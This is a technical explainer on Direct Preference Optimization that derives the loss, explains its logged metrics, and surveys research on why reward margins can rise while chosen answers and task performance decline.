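# Rising reward margins and falling task performance in preference optimisation, and how to test against the supervised baseline

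## What preference optimisation trains and what its logs report

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. In each pair, the answer that a person or another model judged better is called the chosen answer, and the other is called the rejected answer. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning.

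Preference optimisation comes late in a model's training. Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on preference training, describes a pretrained Llama model that correctly completes a sentence about the American president in 2006, then continues with fragments of unrelated web pages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show the model example answers and raise the probability it assigns to them, until it responds in the expected form. Preference optimisation starts from the resulting checkpoint, called the SFT baseline. Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B were all trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a close variant.

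A later training stage can leave a model worse at its tasks than it was at an earlier one. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports benchmark scores for an 8-billion-parameter model after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered its average score by 20.52 points, and DPO then raised it by 10.19. DPO therefore improved on the SFT baseline, but the final model still scored about ten points lower than before either stage. A DPO training log would not show this drop because it contains no task scores.

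### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from a model of how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that a rater choosing between $y_1$ and $y_2$, whose rewards are $r_1$ and $r_2$, prefers $y_1$ with probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1-r_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

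Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred over the other, and a response with a reward 2.2 higher has about a 90% chance. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference between them.

Before DPO, developers fitted a separate reward model to the preference pairs and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers with high reward. To stop it drifting too far, they charged it for departing from a frozen reference model, usually the SFT baseline. Writing $\pi$ for the model in training (the "policy") and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference, the objective is

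$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises that divergence. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference.

This problem has an exact solution, which is what makes DPO possible. For a single prompt, write the KL divergence as the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, flip the sign and divide by $\beta$. The task is now to minimise

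$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log g(y)\big], \qquad g(y)=e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

That would itself be a KL divergence if $g$ were a probability distribution, but its values don't sum to one over all possible answers. Dividing it by its own sum, the partition function $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs this and adds only a constant that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

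$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so they sum to one. With $\beta=0.5$, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by about 7.4. With $\beta=0.1$, it multiplies them by about 22,000.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it runs over every answer the model could conceivably give. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

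$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\rho^*(y)+\beta\log Z(x), \qquad \rho^*(y)=\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The ratio $\rho^*$ is the factor by which the best policy raises or lowers the answer's probability, and $Z$ depends on the prompt alone. The two answers in a preference pair share a prompt, so the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards, and the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. The term cancels. It remains to put the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and look for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most likely. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\rho_\theta$ for the trainable model's ratio to the reference, that means minimising the DPO loss:

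$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Training needs only the probabilities that two models assign to existing text. It no longer uses a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, and the model being trained never has to generate answers.

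A drawback of the cancellation is that the loss constrains only the difference between the two terms, not their common level. Lambert describes the resulting effect, likelihood displacement, in *Lecture 6* of the course accompanying the textbook. The loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls more.

### The metrics and the text behind them

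The DPO loss contains two implicit rewards, one for the chosen answer and one for the rejected answer. Each is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. An implicit reward is positive when training has made the answer more probable and negative when it has made it less probable. The reward margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's, averaged over pairs. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs whose margin is positive.

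Ranking accuracy differs from reward accuracy in that it doesn't use a reference model. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define it as the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They consider it more important in practice than reward accuracy, since users receive answers drawn from the model's probabilities, not from a ratio between two models.

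Preference accuracy and ranking accuracy can give different results for the same pair. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected answer −50, and that after training the figures are −62 and −57. With $\beta=0.1$, the implicit rewards are −0.2 and −0.7, so the margin is +0.5. The pair counts as a success for preference accuracy because the margin is positive, but as a failure for ranking accuracy because −62 is still below −57. Training has also made the chosen answer about seven times less probable.

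All of these quantities are computed from stored answers, which the model in training need not have generated. Rafailov and colleagues describe a recipe in which the SFT model generates both answers in each pair, but they note that practitioners would like to reuse public datasets. According to the RLHF Book, the chosen answers for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model.

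Win rate and held-out task performance both depend on what the model writes. Win rate is how often a judge prefers the model's generated answers to those of a comparison model, or sometimes to a stored answer. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their DPO model's summaries of forum posts with summaries written by people, and GPT-4 preferred the model's about 61% of the time. That figure doesn't show how often the model would beat the SFT baseline. Held-out task performance is the score of the model's generated answers on tasks and items not used in training or in choosing the checkpoint. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measured it by having a 4-billion-parameter model answer 160 questions on each of three tasks, such as sorting a query about company filings into one of five categories. A program compared each output with a known correct answer, and Yuan scored the SFT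 baseline on the same questions in the same way.

The documentation for two widely available training tools shows which of these a developer normally sees. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* describes the fields that its open-source library TRL records, and Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* guide includes a sample log from the company's software.

| Quantity | Text it uses | Field in Hugging Face's log | Field in Thinking Machines' log |
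|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | Stored answers | `rewards/chosen`, `rewards/rejected` | `chosen_reward`, `rejected_reward` |
| Reward margin | Stored pairs | `rewards/margins` | `margin` |
| Preference accuracy | Stored pairs | `rewards/accuracies` | `accuracy` |
| Ranking accuracy | Stored pairs | None | None |
| Win rate | The model's own answers | None | None |
| Held-out task performance | The model's own answers | None | None (separate command) |

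Some of the field names are easy to misread. Thinking Machines' `accuracy` field is preference accuracy and doesn't measure whether answers are correct. Hugging Face's log also has `mean_token_accuracy`, the share of tokens in the chosen answer that match the model's top prediction. Like preference accuracy, it is computed on stored text. The same log gives average log-probabilities for chosen and rejected answers (`logps/chosen` and `logps/rejected`). These averages help to spot a fall in the chosen answer's probability, but they are not enough to calculate ranking accuracy, which requires comparing the two answers in each pair.

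In Yuan's runs, the margin was 7.12 on the training pairs and 6.98 on 98 held-out preference pairs. The similar margins are good evidence against memorisation, but both were measured on answers supplied to the model rather than generated by it.

### Step 0

Before the first update, the model in training is normally an exact copy of the reference. Hugging Face's trainer arranges this by default, taking the starting model as the reference unless the user supplies another. The metrics at that moment follow by hand. For every answer,

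$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=1,\qquad \beta\log 1=0,$$

so both implicit rewards are 0 and every margin is 0, whatever the data and whatever $\beta$. The loss on each pair is $-\log\sigma(0)=-\log\tfrac12=\ln 2\approx 0.693$.

Preference accuracy at step 0 depends on how the software treats ties. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives half credit for a tie, so an untrained copy scores 50%. Under Hugging Face's definition, only a strictly higher reward counts, so exact ties would score 0%, although rounding error or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) may break some of them. A jump in accuracy over the first few steps can therefore result mostly from ties breaking.

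The reward margin is measured relative to the SFT baseline, so the baseline's own margin is zero by construction, however well it performs. A supervised checkpoint that solves 95% of its held-out tasks and one that solves 5% both start with a margin of zero and a loss of 0.693. A positive margin means that the model now favours the chosen answers over the rejected ones more than the baseline did. It doesn't show that the model is better than the baseline, although a curve that climbs from 0 to 3 is easy to misread as a before-and-after comparison of performance.

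The SFT baseline has its own ranking accuracy, win rate and held-out task performance. These have to be measured, and the trained model can score below the baseline on any of them.

Documentation for practitioners tends to pass over this. Fireworks AI, a company that sells model training and hosting, tells its users that "increasing margins indicate the policy is learning preferences". In a narrow sense that is correct. Wills and colleagues show exactly what a positive margin on a pair amounts to:

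$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} > \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The odds of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one are higher than they were under the reference model. Wills and colleagues add that preference accuracy alone does not establish that the quality of generated answers has improved.

The margin's zero point also changes with the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model for their dialogue experiments, so they fine-tuned one on the chosen answers and used it as the reference. If a developer starts training from one checkpoint and uses another as the reference, the margin will generally be nonzero before training begins.

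### The units of the margin

Since the loss passes the margin through $\sigma$, the margin can be read as the predicted log-odds that the chosen answer is preferred. A margin of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, 2.2 to 90%, and 7 to 99.9%. Wills and colleagues prove that a predictor minimising the loss without restriction would have, on each pair, a margin equal to the true log-odds of the preference. If nine raters in ten prefer the chosen answer, the right margin is about 2.2, and a margin of 7 on that pair is overconfident and gives a higher expected loss.

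The margin is an awkward measure of how much a model has changed because it is a log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$. The same two models compared on the same pairs have a margin five times larger at $\beta=0.5$ than at $\beta=0.1$. Rafailov and colleagues used both values, 0.5 for summarisation and 0.1 by default elsewhere.

Whether the method normalises for length matters more. Standard DPO sums log-probabilities over all the tokens in an answer. Length-normalised versions, which Hugging Face's trainer offers as `sigmoid_norm`, divide that sum by the number of tokens. For example, a run might report a margin of 7 when the chosen answer's probability has not changed and only a 100-token rejected answer has become less probable. In a standard run with $\beta=0.1$, the rejected answer has lost 70 nats in total (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm), or 0.7 per token, which makes each token on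 average about half as probable as before. Yuan's runs used length normalisation and $\beta=0.5$, so the same margin means a loss of 14 nats per token, which makes each token on average about 1.2 million times less probable. Yuan warns that these margins are not comparable in scale with the whole-answer figures common in the literature.

Length normalisation can change the sign of the reward margin. If training adds 10 nats to the log-probability of a 200-token chosen answer and 5 nats to that of a 50-token rejected answer, the summed margin is positive. Per token, the gains are 0.05 and 0.10, so the margin is negative. Preference accuracy can therefore change with how the software treats length, but not with $\beta$, which never alters the sign.

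Numerical precision also affects the margin. Yuan trained small add-on weights (adapters) on a model compressed to 4 bits per weight, then loaded the same adapters onto the uncompressed model. The margin on the training pairs dropped from 7.12 to 2.95. On some pairs, the two measurements differed by a factor of up to 3.4.

The logging code can also affect the reported margin. The sample log in the guide from Thinking Machines, taken at step 50, gives a chosen reward of 0.0536 and a rejected reward of 0.0322. The gap is 0.0215, but the log prints a margin of 0.0021, ten times smaller, and the guide's example command sets $\beta$ to 0.1. Because the loss is a convex function of the margin, the average loss over a set of pairs can't be lower than the loss at the average margin. That minimum is 0.6921 for a margin of 0.0021 and 0.6825 for a margin of 0.0215. If all the figures describe the same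 255 pairs, the printed loss of 0.6838 rules out the smaller margin, and the field called `margin` has probably been multiplied by $\beta$ twice. Comparing it with the margin from another tool would then introduce a tenfold error unrelated to the models themselves.

Within a single run, where $\beta$, the length convention and the precision are fixed, a rising margin is still informative about the stored pairs. The RLHF Book suggests watching the margin as a sanity check and says it should rise without the model's sample generations collapsing. The logged preference metrics can't confirm that the generations haven't collapsed, because they are all computed on answers the model was given. A better score on stored pairs therefore doesn't by itself imply that the model generates better answers.

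## How the margin grows while good answers become less likely

The DPO loss on a pair of answers depends only on the difference between their log-ratios. Suppose a model starts with both answers at a log-probability of −100, and training with $\beta=0.1$ lowers the chosen answer to −110 and the rejected answer to −150. The implicit rewards are $0.1\times(-10)=-1$ and $0.1\times(-50)=-5$, so the margin is 4. The loss on the pair drops from 0.693 to $\ln(1+e^{-4})\approx 0.018$. The pair is correct under preference accuracy because the margin is positive, and under ranking accuracy because −110 is above −150. Yet the chosen answer is now $e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$ times less likely than before training.

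Very different models would give the same margin and the same loss:

| Outcome | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both answers fall | −110 | −150 | −1 | −5 | 4 | 0.018 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −80 | −120 | +2 | −2 | 4 | 0.018 |
| Only the chosen answer moves | −60 | −100 | +4 | 0 | 4 | 0.018 |

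The term likelihood displacement comes from *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which measures it by the average log-probability of the chosen answers. Much of the basic evidence is now dated, since it comes from 2024 and from models of at most eight billion parameters. But *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls the problem a critical issue for methods of this family.

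### Where the probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so any probability the two stored answers lose between them goes to other answers. In a made-up example with three possible outputs, the model starts by giving the chosen answer 30%, the rejected answer 30% and everything else 40%.

| Outcome | Chosen | Rejected | Everything else | Margin at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
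| Before training | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0 |
| Chosen answer gains | 59.4% | 0.6% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Everything else gains | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 0.46 |

Both trained models favour the chosen answer over the rejected one by 100 to 1, so they have the same loss. But one of them now gives an answer outside the pair nine times in ten. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports this kind of shift towards answers outside the training data in real runs.

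The toy example exaggerates how much probability one answer frees when it becomes less likely. A real answer of a few dozen words may have a probability of $e^{-100}$, and a fall to $e^{-110}$ frees almost no probability for anything else. Losing that exact string is harmless in itself, but it usually means that similar strings have become less likely too. The same parameters produce thousands of them, and a training step that lowers the probability of one usually lowers many of the others.

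### What one training step does to a pair

Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities, meaning the directions in parameter space that raise each of them fastest. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, write out the gradient of the loss on one pair. In this notation it is

$$\nabla \ell = -\beta\, w\,(g_w-g_l), \qquad w=\sigma(-\text{margin}).$$

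The weight $w$ starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows, reaching 0.018 at a margin of 4. It can shrink too early, while the model still ranks the pair wrongly. In an example from Yuan and colleagues with $\beta=1$, the reference model favours the rejected answer by 3 nats and the trained model favours it by 1. The margin is 2, so the weight has dropped to 0.12.

A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the two log-probabilities, to first order, by

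$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)=\eta\beta w\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\!\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)=\eta\beta w\,\big(g_w\!\cdot g_l-\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big).$$

Subtracting the change in the rejected answer's log-probability from the change in the chosen answer's gives $\eta\beta w\lVert g_w-g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative, so a small enough step on a pair widens the gap between its answers unless $g_w=g_l$. The chosen answer becomes more likely only if $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ exceeds $g_w\cdot g_l$. *AlphaPO* (Gupta, Tang and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general form of this condition.

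The chosen answer becomes less likely only if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is longer. If the chosen answer's gradient has length 1, the rejected answer's has length 2, and the cosine between them is 0.8, then $g_w\cdot g_l=1.6$. Up to the common factor $\eta\beta w$, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by $1-1.6=-0.6$ and the rejected answer's by $1.6-4=-2.4$. The gap widens by 1.8 while both answers become less likely.

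Similar gradients are common because the answers in a pair are often similar. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured the product $g_w\cdot g_l$ for a supervised Llama 3 8B model on the test split of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and found it positive for 71.4% of pairs. In one of their examples, both answers say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the chosen answer adds only that Dan is the protagonist. Lowering the probability of the rejected answer therefore also lowers the probability of most of the chosen one.

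Razin and colleagues turned this intuition into a score that a developer can compute before training. A model represents each prefix of an answer as a vector, called a hidden embedding. Writing $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums of these vectors over the chosen and the rejected answer, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\!\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2,$$

which is the condition above with embeddings in place of gradients. To test it, they took groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from five points between the lowest and the highest scores and ran DPO on each group separately. For every model, the higher a group's score, the more its chosen answers lost. In the low-scoring groups the chosen answers became more likely. Pal and colleagues, in their 2024 paper *Smaug*, had blamed pairs whose texts differ by only a few edits. When Razin and colleagues sorted the same data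 by edit distance, the ordering did not predict displacement. Pairs with a high CHES score often had a longer rejected answer, which fits the requirement that the rejected side's gradient be the longer one.

### The squeezing effect

Rejected answers that the model is very unlikely to write cause a separate problem. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. They find that the gradient for the rejected answer equals the gradient for the chosen one multiplied, in size, by the chosen probability divided by the rejected probability. If the chosen answer has a probability of 10% and the rejected one 0.1%, the rejected answer's gradient is 100 times larger. They conclude that DPO gradually stops promoting chosen answers and only suppresses rejected ones.

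That ratio depends on the choice of units, since the two gradients are equal and opposite with respect to log-probabilities. There is a real asymmetry in the logits, the scores that a model computes for every token and converts into probabilities with the softmax function. Raising a token's logit raises its log-probability at a rate of $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. Supervised training on a token therefore fades out as $p$ approaches 1. When training against a token, the rate is highest as $p$ nears zero, so only the weight $w$ slows the training down once almost no probability is left to remove.

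Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out where the probability goes under this kind of pressure and called the result the squeezing effect. Pushing down one token with a step of size 1 lowers its logit by $1-p$ and raises every other token's logit by that token's own probability. The most likely token gains most. Two invented distributions over four tokens show how much depends on the token under pressure:

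| Token | Unlikely token pushed down: before | After | Likely token pushed down: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top alternative | 70% | 80.6% | 40% | 57.5% |
| Second alternative | 20% | 14.0% | 12% | 13.0% |
| Third alternative | 8% | 5.0% | 8% | 8.3% |
| Token pushed down | 2% | 0.4% | 40% | 21.1% |

Pushing down the likely token frees probability that all the alternatives share. Pushing down the unlikely token frees less than two percentage points, yet the top alternative gains more than ten, taking the rest from the other alternatives. If a good answer begins with the third alternative, that answer loses over a third of its probability even though it isn't part of the calculation.

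The table leaves out the upward push on the chosen answer. If chosen and rejected tokens competed at the same position and every logit could move freely, the side effects of the two pushes would cancel and the chosen token would always gain. But real answers diverge after a few words, and after that the downward push acts on contexts that the upward push doesn't directly affect, so the side effects don't cancel.

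To look for the effect, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data or from UltraFeedback. They tracked the log-probabilities of the stored answers, of paraphrases and of unrelated text. Over eight epochs (passes through the data) of DPO, every answer they tracked became less likely, including ChatGPT's rewordings of the chosen answers. Meanwhile, the total log-probability of the model's top token at each position along the chosen answer rose from −113 to −63. Supervised training had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers by less, from −130 to −90. Ren and Sutherland suggest that such extreme confidence may explain why some preference-trained models repeat phrases, but this is a conjecture.

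DPO usually runs for one epoch rather than eight, so the size of the effect is not typical. Its direction is well supported, because Ren and Sutherland also manipulated the cause, the low probability of the rejected answers. They raised that probability by running supervised training on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, and squeezing weakened. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one trained only on chosen answers, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge.

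The effect also reinforces itself. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a later and longer treatment of the same theory, points out that DPO keeps making rejected answers less likely, and squeezing is strongest when those answers are already unlikely. Yan and colleagues saw the resulting reversal in a toy network with 4 prompts and 10 possible answers. The chosen answers became more likely at first. Once the rejected ones had almost no probability left, the chosen ones became less likely too, and probability shifted to answers absent from the data.

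Their test on real models is less clear. They trained Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems, using chosen and rejected solutions either from the model itself or from elsewhere, and had GPT-4 mark the results. The 13-billion-parameter model earned full marks on 32.2% of problems before DPO, 37.1% after training on its own solutions and 26.8% after training on outside ones. For the 33-billion-parameter model the figures were 44.5%, 47.5% and 46.6%, so outside solutions did not lower its score. Changing where the solutions come from also changes their quality and style, and the experiment can't separate those effects from the effect of low probability.

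### When the opposite answer gains

Razin and colleagues tested a simple case with a single prompt and one-word answers, in which the model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. After one epoch of supervised training, they ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt, repeated this ten times and recorded the largest drop in the preferred word's probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. This was harmless because variants such as lower-case "yes" took its place. When they trained it to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that became more likely included "No" and "Never". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely.

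Suppose, as a one-dimensional simplification, that a model places words on a scale from negative to affirmative, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1, and that a word's logit is its position times the model's current state. Training the model to favour "No" over "Never" moves the state in the direction of their difference, $-1-(-2)=+1$. That step changes the logit of "Never" by −2, of "No" by −1 and of "Yes" by +1. The margin of "No" over "Never" grows by 1, but "Yes" gains most. This happens because the difference between the two negative words cancels out the negativity they share, which is what separates them from "Yes". The theorems in *Unintentional Unalignment* generalise this to the vectors that language models use for words.

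The same thing happened with whole answers. Razin and colleagues tried to make two moderately safe models refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two answers per prompt from each model, labelled refusals as better, and trained with DPO on the pairs. The share of unsafe requests refused fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For over 70% of prompts, both sampled answers had been refusals, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like "No" over "Never". Each model was trained on answers it had written itself, so training on fresh answers does not always prevent displacement.

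When only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores were kept, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more brought back the drop in refusals. This is strong evidence that pairs of similar responses contribute to the problem, although discarding 85% of a dataset would be a serious loss in a broader task.

### Why a fall can be expected, and when it does harm

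A falling chosen probability is not always a malfunction. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that it should fall in the standard recipe. Their argument rests on an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big).$$

The left side is the average implicit reward of answers drawn from the reference model. The right side is negative whenever the trained model differs from the reference. If developers fine-tuned the reference on the chosen answers until its output resembled them, the chosen answers are roughly draws from the reference, so their average reward has to fall. In a test with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on summaries of forum posts, the chosen rewards fell when supervised training came first and stayed above zero when it didn't.

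The identity constrains only the average log-ratio over everything the reference model would write, so an individual answer can still become more likely. In one outcome of the three-answer example, the chosen answer nearly doubles in probability, but the average log-ratio over the reference model's answers is still −0.97 because the collapse of the rejected answer outweighs the gain. Chosen answers must become less likely only if they are typical of the reference model's output. Even when this fall is expected, it may not be safe. Rafailov and colleagues themselves warn that DPO then lowers the likelihood of all the data in favour of extrapolated answers.

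Some displacement may even help. Gupta and colleagues added a parameter to SimPO, a length-normalised relative of DPO that needs no reference model, to control how strongly training lowers the probability of chosen answers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best setting had a length-adjusted win rate of 45.4% on AlpacaEval 2, against 42.1% for SimPO and 39.2% for DPO. It displaced probability less than SimPO did, but settings that limited displacement further scored worse. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also finds that raising the likelihood of chosen answers doesn't reliably improve win rates. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that learning from rejected answers contributes to DPO's advantage over supervised training on unfamiliar prompts. These results mostly concern judged preference in open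 conversation, where a good answer can be worded in many acceptable ways.

Displacement does harm if the answers that gain probability do the job less well than those that lose it. A conversational reply can lose probability to a paraphrase without harm. But when a task has only one correct label, any probability that label loses goes to wrong answers, and in a refusal task the nearest alternative may be compliance. Razin and colleagues concede that displacement must often be harmless in general instruction following, since DPO has improved so many models there.

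The amount of training also matters. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on forum summaries for four epochs and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the starting model. The DPO model won 51.8% of comparisons after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in every later epoch. Displacement had therefore begun while the model was still marginally better than its baseline, and it continued as the model became clearly worse. In one 2026 training run, by contrast, the chosen reward stayed flat and performance on a task still collapsed.

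### Changes to the loss

The logistic loss has a finite best margin only where raters disagree, and most datasets record one verdict per pair. The observed preference rate on that pair is then 100%, and the margin that fits it best is infinite. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the logistic curve with a squared error around a finite target:

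$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(\log\rho_\theta(y_w)-\log\rho_\theta(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2.$$

With $\tau=0.1$, training targets a gap of 5 nats and reduces the gap if it overshoots. This stops the margin from growing without limit but doesn't prevent displacement, because the loss still depends only on the gap. With a target of 40 nats, all three trained outcomes in the first table would have an IPO loss of exactly zero. Razin and colleagues found displacement under IPO as well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, all over-optimised at model sizes from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

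A retention term acts directly on the chosen answer's log-probability by adding a supervised loss, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, which penalises lowering both answers together. In the earlier gradient example, the chosen answer's log-probability moved by $-0.6\,\beta w$ per unit step. The retention term adds $\lambda$ to that. At the start of training, with $\beta=0.1$ and $w=0.5$, the chosen answer's log-probability rises for any $\lambda$ above 0.03. As the margin grows, $w$ shrinks and the supervised loss accounts for a larger share of the update.

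*Smaug* proposed an early penalty of this kind, and several later methods include one. In the refusal experiment, a retention term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised refusal rates further. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* adds that a model can over-optimise the likelihood itself, so that the chosen answers become more probable while the answers it generates get worse. A more basic limit is that the term maintains the probability of the chosen answers in the dataset but does not directly protect performance on an off-target task.

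DPO-Shift keeps the logistic loss and multiplies the rejected answer's reward by a factor $f$ below 1. In the gradient example, the chosen answer's change becomes $1-1.6f$. At $f=0.5$ this is positive (+0.2), but the true margin grows by only 0.6 instead of 1.8. Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds whenever the gradients are aligned in the usual way. They recommend a factor close to 1, which sacrifices little margin, but in the example $f=0.95$ would leave the chosen answer falling almost as fast as under DPO. They report that DPO-Shift beat DPO on MT-Bench, a judged test of conversation, with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B, so a developer who picked the model with the larger margin would have picked the worse one.

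Yan and colleagues tried something similar by giving the rejected answer its own, smaller $\beta$. With the chosen answer's $\beta$ at 0.1, poem-writing scores fell once the rejected answer's $\beta$ went below about 0.08. Weakening the push against the rejected answer too much makes DPO behave like plain supervised training.

Cal-DPO (Xiao et al., 2024) calibrates the implicit rewards to an absolute scale, with a positive target for the chosen answer and a negative target for the rejected one. Like the retention term, it breaks the tie between the outcomes in the first table.

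Pipano and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty from which DPO derives. They prove that the same DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises only changes to the answers in the dataset. For an answer whose probability has changed by a factor $t$, the KL penalty uses the function $t\log t$, which is lowest at $t=1/e\approx0.37$. Under that objective, the penalty is therefore lowest when the dataset's answers lose almost two thirds of their probability. The optimal model lowers their probability by at least that much whenever some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high, which is nearly always the case. A function with its minimum at $t=1$ or above avoids this incentive.

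Their choice, $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, gives a loss called SquaredPO. It works like DPO with a separate $\beta$ for each answer. If an answer drops to a tenth of its original probability, its $\beta$ becomes ten times larger. In the four-epoch experiment, only 4.21% of the chosen answers whose probability fell in the first epoch kept falling. SquaredPO's win rate against the starting model was 50.8% after one epoch and 51.0% after four, so it prevented the damage but hardly improved on the baseline. The chosen answers still lost some probability, and they prove only that their condition is necessary for preventing displacement.

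### Which logged quantities reveal it

The margin hides displacement because it combines the chosen and rejected rewards into one number, so the first step is to track them separately. When training starts from the reference model and the loss uses whole-answer log-probabilities, a negative average chosen reward is displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition. The raw log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers give the same information without the scaling by $\beta$.

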